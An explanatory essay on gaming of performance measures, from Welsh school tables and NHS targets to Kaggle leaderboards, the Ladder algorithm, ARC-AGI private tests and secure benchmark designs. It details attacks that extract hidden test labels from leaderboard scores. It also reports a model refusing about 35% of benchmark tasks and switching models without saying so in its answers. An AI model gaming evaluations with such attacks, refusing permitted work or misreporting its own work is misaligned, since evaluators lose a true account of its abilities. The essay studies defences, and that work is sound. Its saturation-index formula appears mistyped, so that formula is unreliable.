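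Other hospitals changed the records or neglected patients whom the targets did not cover. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, collected these examples:

- Auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had been doing so for about three years or longer, so the practice began before the star ratings.
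- Spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.
- A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.

Nobody systematically audited the figures, so the extent of the gaming is unknown, but patient surveys provide a partial check. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The survey figure was 69% two years earlier, which suggests that emergency care got faster, though not to the level that hospitals claimed.

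The hospital case provides weaker evidence than the school case of the effect of publication itself. England ranked hospitals and also threatened to dismiss their managers, whereas people in the Welsh health service believed that missing a target would bring extra money. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences.

### What Wales did next

By 2011 the Welsh government was losing control over how schools were compared. BBC Wales obtained each school's results through a freedom of information request and published its own ranking. The education minister, Leighton Andrews, responded that league tables were divisive and misleading, and that if they were the key to good schools, England would top the PISA scores. He also pointed to Finland, which did well without them (Andrews, 2011).

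In December of that year, however, Wales began publishing a performance band for every secondary school, from 1 (best) to 5 (most in need of improvement). The bands combined exam results with attendance, and took account of progress over time and pupils' poverty. Andrews said this was not "labelling, naming or shaming". The bands were a coarsened metric, from which parents could see roughly how a school was doing without seeing it ranked against every other. Union leaders thought parents would treat them as a league table anyway, and Tes' *Wales reconsiders and returns to a form of ranking* reported one prediction that schools in the bottom band would lose pupils, then funding, then teachers.

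The league-table study helped bring about the change. In the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, David Reynolds, a senior policy adviser in Wales, calls it "quite seminal research" for the banding system.

In 2015, Wales began colour-coding schools from green to red according to how much help each needed. It suspended the colour codes during the pandemic and scrapped them in 2022. According to BBC News' *Education*, critics said the colours labelled schools and encouraged competition. Schools now evaluate themselves and publish a summary of their priorities for improvement.

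Later test results do not settle whether Wales was right to drop the tables in 2001 or the colour codes in 2022. The IFS, a British economics research institute, found that Welsh PISA scores fell by about 20 points in 2022 to their lowest level ever, while England's were fairly stable. It suggested giving parents a report card on each school without bringing back league tables. *Wales slips further behind other UK nations in international school tests* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that Welsh pupils scored significantly lower in science in the 2025 tests than pupils in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Scotland and Northern Ireland had also given up league tables by 2002, so the lack of tables cannot by itself explain why Wales was behind them. England's lead is also in dispute. *Were English pupils' scores artificially inflated in international PISA tests?* (Shipton, 2026) reported doubts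 about the English results.

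## Kaggle leaderboards and the Ladder algorithm

The economists who studied Wales had to judge schools by the same exam results that schools were under pressure to improve. Machine-learning contests offer a cleaner comparison. Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, scores every entry on two similar sets of data and shows contestants only one of the scores until the contest ends. If contestants overfit to the visible score, it should end up higher than the hidden one.

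### Public and private scores

The organisation behind a Kaggle contest gives contestants a training set of examples with the correct answers, or labels, and a test set without labels. Contestants use their models to predict the missing labels and upload the predictions, which Kaggle's server compares with the real labels.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes how Kaggle scores submissions. Kaggle splits the test set into a public part and a private part and doesn't tell contestants which examples are in which. The server scores each submission on both parts, but the leaderboard shows only the public score. When the contest closes, Kaggle reveals the private scores and uses them to choose the winner. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit.

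The limit is meant to reduce adaptive overfitting, which is using repeated scores to fit a system to a fixed test without seeing the test itself. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a contestant changes a model, sees the public score rise by 0.1 percentage points and keeps the change. Part of the rise may be luck with the particular examples in the public part of the test. Over hundreds of such decisions, the luck accumulates, and the public score increasingly overstates how well the model would do on new data.

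Leaderboard scores become unreliable more because contestants react to them than because there are many models. Suppose a public test has n = 10,000 labels and contestants fix k = 400 models before anyone sees a score. By a standard statistical bound, the chance that any of the 400 scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). This bound is 5% when ε is 0.022, so all 400 scores are very likely to be within 2.2 percentage points of the truth. The bound no longer holds once contestants use earlier scores to choose later models.

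### How random guesses reveal hidden labels

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far the public score can drift by describing an attack that requires no model and no knowledge of the data. Suppose every label is either 0 or 1. The attacker takes four steps:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better and discard the rest.
3. For each example, take a majority vote among the lists that remain.
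4. Submit the result of the votes.

With 10,000 labels, most random lists score between 49% and 51%. The lists that the attacker keeps average about 50.4%, so each one is a slightly informative vote on every label. If the attacker submits 400 lists, they keep about 200, and the majority vote of those lists is right on about 54.5% of the public labels.

Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), which is 0.2 for k = 400 submissions and n = 10,000 labels. Their theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, but for a large test it is about 0.225, which gives the 4.5 percentage points above. Doubling the gain takes four times as many submissions, so 1,600 would add about 9 points. A cruder attacker who changed one label at a time and watched the score would learn only 400 labels from 400 submissions, for a gain of 2 points.

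*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) strengthens the attack by reversing every label in the lists that score below 50%, so that those lists help too. In a simulation with 1,000 labels, this raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

None of the attacker's gain on the public leaderboard reflects better prediction. When Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 private ones, the attacker's final list did no better than guessing on the private labels. Splitting the labels therefore protects the prize but not the public leaderboard. Zheng points out that an inflated leaderboard still does harm, because it tempts inexperienced contestants to overfit and ranks honest ones below hackers.

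Modest coarsening of the scores doesn't stop the attack, which works as long as they are accurate to within about 1/√n for n labels, or one percentage point for 10,000 labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to 0.001 of a percentage point. Showing only exact ranks doesn't stop the attack either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one label at a time and watches whether one account overtakes the other, until every label is right. Scores can leak information about the private test sets of language-model benchmarks such as ARC-AGI in the same way.

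### The Ladder, line by line

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell contestants less. Under their Ladder algorithm, a team gets a new score only when it clearly beats its own previous best. The organiser chooses a margin, η, and the server then follows these steps for each team:

1. Set the announced score R to minus infinity, so that the first submission always gets a score.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its accuracy h on the public labels without showing it.
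3. If h is greater than R + η, change R to h, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, leave R as it is.
5. Show R, then wait for the next submission and return to step 2.

With a margin of one percentage point, a team might see the following:

| Submission | Actual accuracy | Accuracy to beat | Announced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.32% | None | 70% |
| 2 | 70.81% | 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 65.12% | 71% | 70% |
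| 4 | 71.34% | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.90% | 72% | 71% |

The team can't tell that its second submission was slightly better than its first, or that its third was far worse. Hiding these differences defeats the attack with random lists, because the attacker no longer learns which lists scored above 50%. It also deprives honest contestants of useful feedback, so they may abandon an idea that helped slightly.

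The proof relies on a limit to how much information the server can reveal. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so with a margin of one point the announced score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions a team makes. Blum and Hardt show that all the server's replies can be encoded in (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits, where η is the margin and k is the number of submissions. For 400 submissions, that is about 1,760 bits, compared with up to 5,300 if the server announced exact scores on a test of 10,000 labels. For 10,000 submissions, the figures are about 2,240 and up to 133,000 bits.

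The resulting guarantee concerns the gap between a team's announced score and the true accuracy of its best submission so far. With a suitable margin, the largest such gap is very likely to be at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

where k is again the number of submissions and n the number of public labels. If constants are ignored and n is 10,000, this rises from 0.08 to 0.10 as submissions go from 400 to 10,000. The equivalent figure for an ordinary leaderboard, √(k/n), rises from 0.2 to 1. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if contestants ignore the scores.

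The Ladder achieves this by reliably scoring only each team's best submission, whereas an ordinary leaderboard tries to score them all. Earlier research had shown that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can use n test examples to accurately score many more than n² models if people choose each model after seeing the previous scores.

However, Zheng calculated that reducing the error from 10 percentage points to one raises the number of labels needed from roughly 1,000 to roughly a million. Contestants near the top are often separated by less than one point. Zheng also found that the separate margin is unnecessary, because showing each team's best score so far, rounded to the chosen precision, is enough.

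### A margin that adjusts itself

Choosing one margin that suits a whole contest is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates its own. For each example, the server checks whether the new submission did better than, worse than or the same as the team's previous best. It then calculates the standard deviation, s, of these differences and announces a new score only if the improvement is greater than s/√n.

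Suppose the test has 10,000 labels. If exactly one of two submissions is right on 4% of the examples, s is about 0.2 and the margin is 0.2 percentage points. If exactly one is right on 25%, the margin is 0.5 points. Similar submissions need a smaller improvement because chance affects both of them in much the same way.

Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic, and Zheng found a way to beat it. The attacker submits a list with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, then repeatedly swaps one 0 with one 1. If both labels were wrong before the swap, accuracy rises by 2/n. The margin for this change is only about 1.4/n, so the server announces the improvement. Correcting a single label would raise accuracy by 1/n against a margin of exactly 1/n, so the server would not announce it.

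In the simulation with 4,000 public labels, Kaggle's ordinary method greatly overstated the accuracy of an attacker using random lists. The self-adjusting Ladder gave the attacker a score no higher than the best of those lists would be expected to get by chance.

Blum and Hardt then applied the Ladder algorithm to a real contest, in which 200 teams had tried to predict the quality of photographs. They recalculated the leaderboards from 1,785 submissions, using 3,600 public examples and 8,400 private ones. The rankings hardly changed. In the private top ten, the sixth and eighth submissions swapped places, and in the public top ten, the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order. These differences were too small to be statistically significant.

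This shows that the Ladder can produce nearly the same ranking while revealing less. It doesn't show that the Ladder reduces overfitting in practice, because this contest had very little overfitting. It also doesn't measure what contestants lose, because they had built all 1,785 submissions with the help of ordinary scores. Measuring that loss would require a contest that used the Ladder from the start.

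### Adding noise with the reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, address the same problem for anyone who analyses data, including scientists who test many hypotheses on one dataset. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Each time the analyst wants to check a model, Thresholdout proceeds as follows:

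1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as one percentage point, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, report the training accuracy.
4. If it is larger, report the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

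Suppose a model scores 82% on the training data and 81.5% on the holdout. The analyst will probably see 82% and learn only that the two scores are close. If the model instead scores 90% on the training data and 80% on the holdout, the analyst will see a figure near 80% and know that the model has overfitted.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the members are the examples in the holdout. Changing one example barely alters the answers, so the analyst can't learn enough about individual examples to fit a model to them, even when using each answer to decide what to ask next.

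The number of models Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit. The number of overfitting models it can handle grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size, as Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*. In an experiment on artificial data, where no model could do better than 50%, Thresholdout correctly reported accuracy close to 50%, according to KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015).

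Hardt describes the Ladder as a variant of this method that is more accurate for leaderboards. Hardt (2017) showed in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that combining the two ideas in a randomised Ladder reduces the error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. For 10,000 labels, again ignoring constants, the error falls from 0.046 to 0.025.

### Baidu exceeds the limit

In 2015 a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu got round a submission limit on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to test image-recognition software. The contest's organisers kept the test labels on a server and allowed two submissions a week. In May, Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94% (AIwire, 2015).

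After checking their records, the organisers told contestants that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March (ImageNet, 2015). One account keeping to the limit could have made about 48 in the whole period. The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team not to submit anything for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake.

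The organisers identified two ways the extra submissions could have helped Baidu. It could have tried many nearly identical models and reported whichever happened to score best. It could also have used the test results to decide which methods to develop further.

A rough calculation suggests that picking the luckiest model could have mattered, but that the extra submissions added little to the advantage from luck. The test had 100,000 images, so chance would typically shift a 4.6% error rate by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good models had made independent errors, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it really was, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. With 48 models, the figure would have been about 0.15. Similar models make many of the same errors, so the actual advantage from luck would have been smaller. Using test results to guide further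 development can distort scores much more, as the attack with random lists shows, but nobody outside the team could tell how much this had affected Baidu's results.

The Ladder would not have fully solved this problem, because it keeps a separate best score for each account. In Zheng's version of the guarantee, the possible error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so 30 accounts roughly triple it. Someone who opened a new account for every submission would get the same information as from an ordinary leaderboard. Both the submission limit and the Ladder depend on knowing who is submitting.

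### Little overfitting in Kaggle contests

These theoretical results describe the worst case. To find out what usually happens, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by simple accuracy.

In the four of these with the most submissions, public and private scores rose together. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point. One of the four, a speech-recognition contest, had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public examples, or more than seven submissions per example. Its best models did slightly better on the private examples than on the public ones.

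Five of the 34 contests had large gaps, but all five had other problems. One had not divided its examples at random. The others had very small test sets. One of these had only 90 public examples, and another had data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

In most of the largest contests, public and private scores differed by more than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions, which suggests some overfitting to the public leaderboard. The differences were too small to change the broad results of the contests.

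Roelofs and colleagues conclude that their findings cast doubt on whether limiting test-set reuse makes machine learning more reliable, but the contests they studied already limited submissions and kept the deciding score secret. Contestants who knew that the private score would decide the prize had good reason not to overfit to the public one. The study therefore shows that overfitting was rare when organisers withheld a second score, but not how common it would have been otherwise.

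### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Evidence from openly available tests fills part of that gap. Researchers had spent years tuning models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and on a part of ImageNet whose labels anyone could download. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, using images from the same sources and following the original instructions for choosing and labelling them as closely as they could. They tested models from about a decade of research on the new sets.

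| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

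Every model scored lower on the new tests, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The pattern of the drops does not fit adaptive overfitting. Overfitting should have lowered the scores of later models most, because they came after more tuning on the original tests, but the best models fell least and the ranking hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

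Those ratios slightly overstate the case, because scores on the easier test are closer to 100% and have less room to rise. From AlexNet to the best ImageNet model, errors fell by 61% on the original test and 50% on the new one. Still, accuracy on the new images did not level off, as it would have if most of the apparent progress had come from overfitting.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They had recorded how many paid workers picked each image as belonging to its category. In the main ImageNet test, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When they used images with an average of 93%, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. A small difference in how people selected the images could therefore account for the whole drop.

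Tuning could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since that would produce the same ranking. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn at random from the original collection and kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none for either benchmark.

They offer two explanations for why heavy reuse of the test set did little damage. Researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, since they tend to keep a change that clearly beats the previous best and ignore all other scores. The models may also be too similar for reuse to cause much overfitting. Most researchers train the same kinds of network by the same methods on the same data, so they have far fewer distinct options than an attacker submitting random lists. On CIFAR-10, many models made the same mistakes. The evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

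Both explanations depend on how people normally work, so neither implies that a test is safe from someone who sets out to extract its labels, as an AI agent might when searching for a hidden scoring rule.

### Hardt's later view of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the Ladder and the reusable holdout and worked on the Kaggle study, has since written *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), a book on why benchmarks succeeded. In a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article of the same name, based on the book, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised locking test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field advanced anyway. Hardt argues that this worked because rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet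 models on a deliberately different dataset, the models ranked in the same order.

Hardt is less confident about language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". ImageNet contestants all trained on the same images, whereas developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, and evaluators can't tell how much of it resembles the test. A worse model can score higher because it trained on more text that resembles the test, so even the ranking may be wrong.

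Hardt's solution to this problem is to train every model further on the same examples of the task before testing it, so that they all get the same practice. A teacher who can't stop some pupils from getting past papers could likewise give them to the whole class. The method requires access to train every model in the comparison, which developers don't always give.

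## ARC-AGI's private test sets

The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, try to keep the test questions away from the people who build the models, whereas Hardt's solution is to give every model the same practice before a test. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the tests and an annual contest.

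### What the puzzles ask

In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling each enclosed shape with red. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. People find the tasks fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the first version's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. For the second version, the organisers used only tasks that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

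The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, at each step the player gets a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, with no rules and no stated goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which comes from people playing for the first time.

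ARC-AGI's puzzles are meant to measure how well a model handles new problems, so a score means little if the model has already trained on those puzzles.

### Who can see which tasks

ARC Prize divides the tasks of each version into three sets.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
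| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

The table leaves out the public training tasks in the first two versions. The blogger ddxgz gives a total of 135 games for the third version. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 25 public games, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions 55 in semi-private testing, which leaves 55 for the private set.

Anyone can download the public tasks, train on them and announce a score. ARC Prize lists such scores on a separate community leaderboard and does not normally check them.

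ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. It runs the tests itself, but it has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, and it acknowledges that some may leak over time. It requires every developer to sign a zero-retention agreement, promising not to keep the prompts. On the first two versions of ARC-AGI, it gives models no tools, and it specifically rules out web search because a search could put a task's text on the web. It tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing while they improve a model, and it gives sponsors no special access. It limits each run to $10,000, although ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of one result at about $26,000.

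Only a few trusted parties can see the private tasks, which decide the annual contest on Kaggle. Contestants submit programs, and the organisers run them on these tasks. The winning programs can run offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), so no outside company needs to receive the tasks.

### 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks

Keeping the first version's 100 test tasks private did not fully protect them, because contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them by 2024. ARC Prize's organisers acknowledged that this created a real risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), which also reviews how to run AI contests.

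Contestants can overfit to a hidden test without seeing its tasks by keeping the changes that raise their score, as they can on Kaggle's public leaderboards.

Luck adds to the problem on a test of only 100 puzzles, because a program that would solve 30% of all such puzzles can easily score 25% or 35%. But the attack with random lists of labels would gain little here, because a randomly coloured grid is almost never right.

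ARC Prize has since released ARC-AGI-2 with new tasks, and now plans to release a new version roughly every year so that important results come from tasks with little exposure. The contest uses the private tasks only for the private leaderboard, which Kaggle hides until the end. Hiding these scores matters more as the contest grows. Faisal reports 98,208 entries to the two Kaggle contests of 2026, nearly ten times the number of scores that had worried the organisers in 2024.

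ARC Prize also compares each model's public and semi-private scores. Models usually do better on the public tasks, which anyone can train on, so a shrinking gap may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap is hard to interpret once models solve nearly every task. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models at 98.5% on the first version, and at scores that high the gap must be small whether or not any tasks leaked.

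ARC Prize uses a similar comparison to check outside entries. It accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limit for ARC-AGI-2 is tight because its two sets are closely matched in difficulty, but it may be too tight for a set of 120 tasks. If the organisers had divided the tasks at random, a system that solves half of them and has no advantage on the public ones would get two scores about five points apart on average. Matching the difficulty reduces that gap, but probably not to zero.

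None of these measures hides the puzzle format. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without access to the real ones. On a private set of puzzle games made by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that this did not rule out a broader gain in reasoning, and Ning later agreed that there had been one, though a smaller one.

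The best entry in the 2026 contest solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Systems can therefore do very well on this benchmark without anyone having sent the questions to an AI company. That makes commercial models' similar scores on the semi-private tasks easier to believe, though it doesn't rule out that a developer had kept some of those tasks.

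### ARC Prize declines to test Fable 5

In June 2026, ARC Prize refused to run its semi-private tests on Claude Fable 5, then a new Anthropic model. Under its terms for the model, Anthropic had to retain prompts, so testing would have left the company with a copy of the questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

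The refusal protected the tasks but left the public with weaker information. Zeng and colleagues reported a score of about 99% on the public games, which ARC Prize had not verified. They used Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8, with their own software to help the models test theories about each game. They ran Opus 4.8 first, tried Fable 5 on any game where it scored below 80, and kept the better result. In July, ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%, according to The Decoder. The extra software may account for most of the difference, but a reader who saw only the first figure would have had a much higher estimate of what the model could do alone.

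ARC Prize kept testing other Anthropic models, including Opus 5 in July. In November it published results for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, which scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Because ARC Prize requires a zero-retention agreement from every developer it tests, Anthropic had presumably agreed by then not to keep the prompts. So the dispute seems to have ended with an exemption for ARC Prize, which still has to trust Anthropic to honour it.

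The same difficulty arises with any model that runs only on its developer's computers. The model has to read each question to answer it, so the question must reach those computers in readable form. A developer that has promised to delete the question might still keep it by mistake, for instance in an error log that someone later adds to the training data, and the tester has no way to check. Testers can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers of the leading closed models rarely allow that, because the weights are worth a great deal and could be used to cause harm.

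### Double-blind evaluation

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a closed model without the tester seeing the model's weights or the developer seeing the test questions. Both are loaded into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. The chip keeps the enclave's memory encrypted, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it.

Both sides also need proof that the enclave is running the right software. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software, which is a short code calculated from the software's files. Any change to the files produces a different code. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

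The test then goes as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together, and one of them starts an enclave on a rented machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash and compares it with the hash of the software it expects.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the test.
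4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and the scoring code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages, provided that a program confirms that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

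If everything works, the signed hash proves which software handled the questions, and the code review shows that this software could not have passed them on. The proof holds only if the chip's manufacturer and the company renting out the computer don't conspire against the users. It also relies on some of the manufacturer's low-level software, which outsiders can't inspect.

Trask and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind. The questions came from a reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, had used only five questions and GPT-2, an old model whose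 weights were already public.

The trial fell short of the full method in two ways that matter for secrecy. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code that handled its questions, because removing Google's proprietary functions from that code would have taken too much work. Uninspected code could in principle copy the questions out of the enclave. The method also works best when the computer's owner has no reason to help the model's developer, but Google owned the model, rented out the computer, and ran the service that signed and checked the enclave's report.

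Even with a perfect enclave, giving the developer a score for every new model would slowly reveal information about the questions, as it did in the ARC contests. The enclave also can't show that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. A developer that keeps prompts to look for misuse would have to stop keeping them during the test. DeepLearning.AI's description of Anthropic's rules as "protective policies" suggests this could have been an obstacle with Fable 5.

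Encryption adds under 5% to the computing, which is less of a problem than might be expected. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. However, they used a single graphics chip, and the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

### The sealed exam

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose keeping questions secret only until the test is over. They take the idea from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants know the rules and the general syllabus but see the problems only on the day. Their version for language models has these steps:

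1. The organisers publish the rules, including the format of answers, the limits on time and length, and the method of scoring. They do not reveal the types of task.
2. They invite outsiders to submit difficult tasks. Anyone who contributes a task may not enter a model, unless strict rules keep the two roles apart.
3. A small committee selects the tasks, looks for close copies online, and locks the tasks and scoring code in an encrypted archive. It publishes the archive's hash.
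4. Developers submit their final models. They can hand over the weights or promise to keep a particular version running unchanged on their own servers.
5. The organisers test every model with the same software and settings.
6. They publish the scores, and then the tasks, the scoring code and the testing software.

The hash lets anyone confirm that the organisers did not change the tasks after seeing the entries. Freezing the models first stops developers from tuning them to the questions and makes each developer commit to one model instead of trying many and reporting the best. Hiding the task types also makes it harder to train for a particular format, as Anthropic may have done with ARC-AGI-3.

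Publishing everything lets outsiders find mistakes, which they can't do with a permanently private test. Cruz and Aji give the example of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on it, but after researchers corrected faulty questions, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude.

The sealed exam would also have made Anthropic's retention of prompts much less important. The questions need protection only from the sealing of the archive until the last answer. Once the exam ends, everybody has them, so it does no harm if a developer has kept a copy.

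During that time, though, a developer whose model runs on its own servers could still change the model, give it tools that the rules forbid, or send hard questions to a different one. This can happen without any intention to cheat. When evaluators ran Fable 5 on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, it refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the answer. Cruz and Aji suggest asking some questions twice to catch unstable behaviour, but they accept that this can't reveal everything that happens on a developer's servers. They would report results from developer-run models separately and give more weight to models that the organisers run themselves.

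The exam also depends on a committee that doesn't leak the tasks and on testing software without serious bugs. A model's training data may include a similar problem even if the exact task is new. With only a few tasks, the ranking may reflect the committee's choice of subjects more than the models' general quality. Cruz and Aji have not run a trial, so nobody yet knows whether enough people would write good tasks for an exam that uses each one only once.

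If ARC Prize adopted the sealed exam, it could no longer test models as they come out and compare them with earlier ones on the same tasks. A model released the day after a yearly exam would have no score for months, and each exam would need a new set of games, which the organisers would first have to try out on people. ARC Prize already replaces its tasks about once a year and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but it has to keep each semi-private set secret for as long as it uses the set to test new models.

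## Whether private benchmarks outlast public ones

ARC Prize works hard to hide its tasks and still replaces them about once a year. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 text benchmarks for language models and found no meaningful difference in how long private and public ones stay useful. The paper measured saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models. A benchmark can saturate because models have gamed it, but also because they have mastered the task.

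### How the saturation index works

For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues took the top five scores from a public leaderboard. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the gap that chance might produce. If s₁ and s₅ are those two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of test items, the calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].
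2. Divide the gap by the standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
3. Turn the result into an index between 0 and 1: index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on a test of 10,000 items. The square root of n is 100, so the standard error is √[(0.09 + 0.1056) / 100], or 0.044. R is the score gap divided by the standard error, 0.02 / 0.044, or 0.45. The index is exp(−0.45²), or about 0.82, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated.

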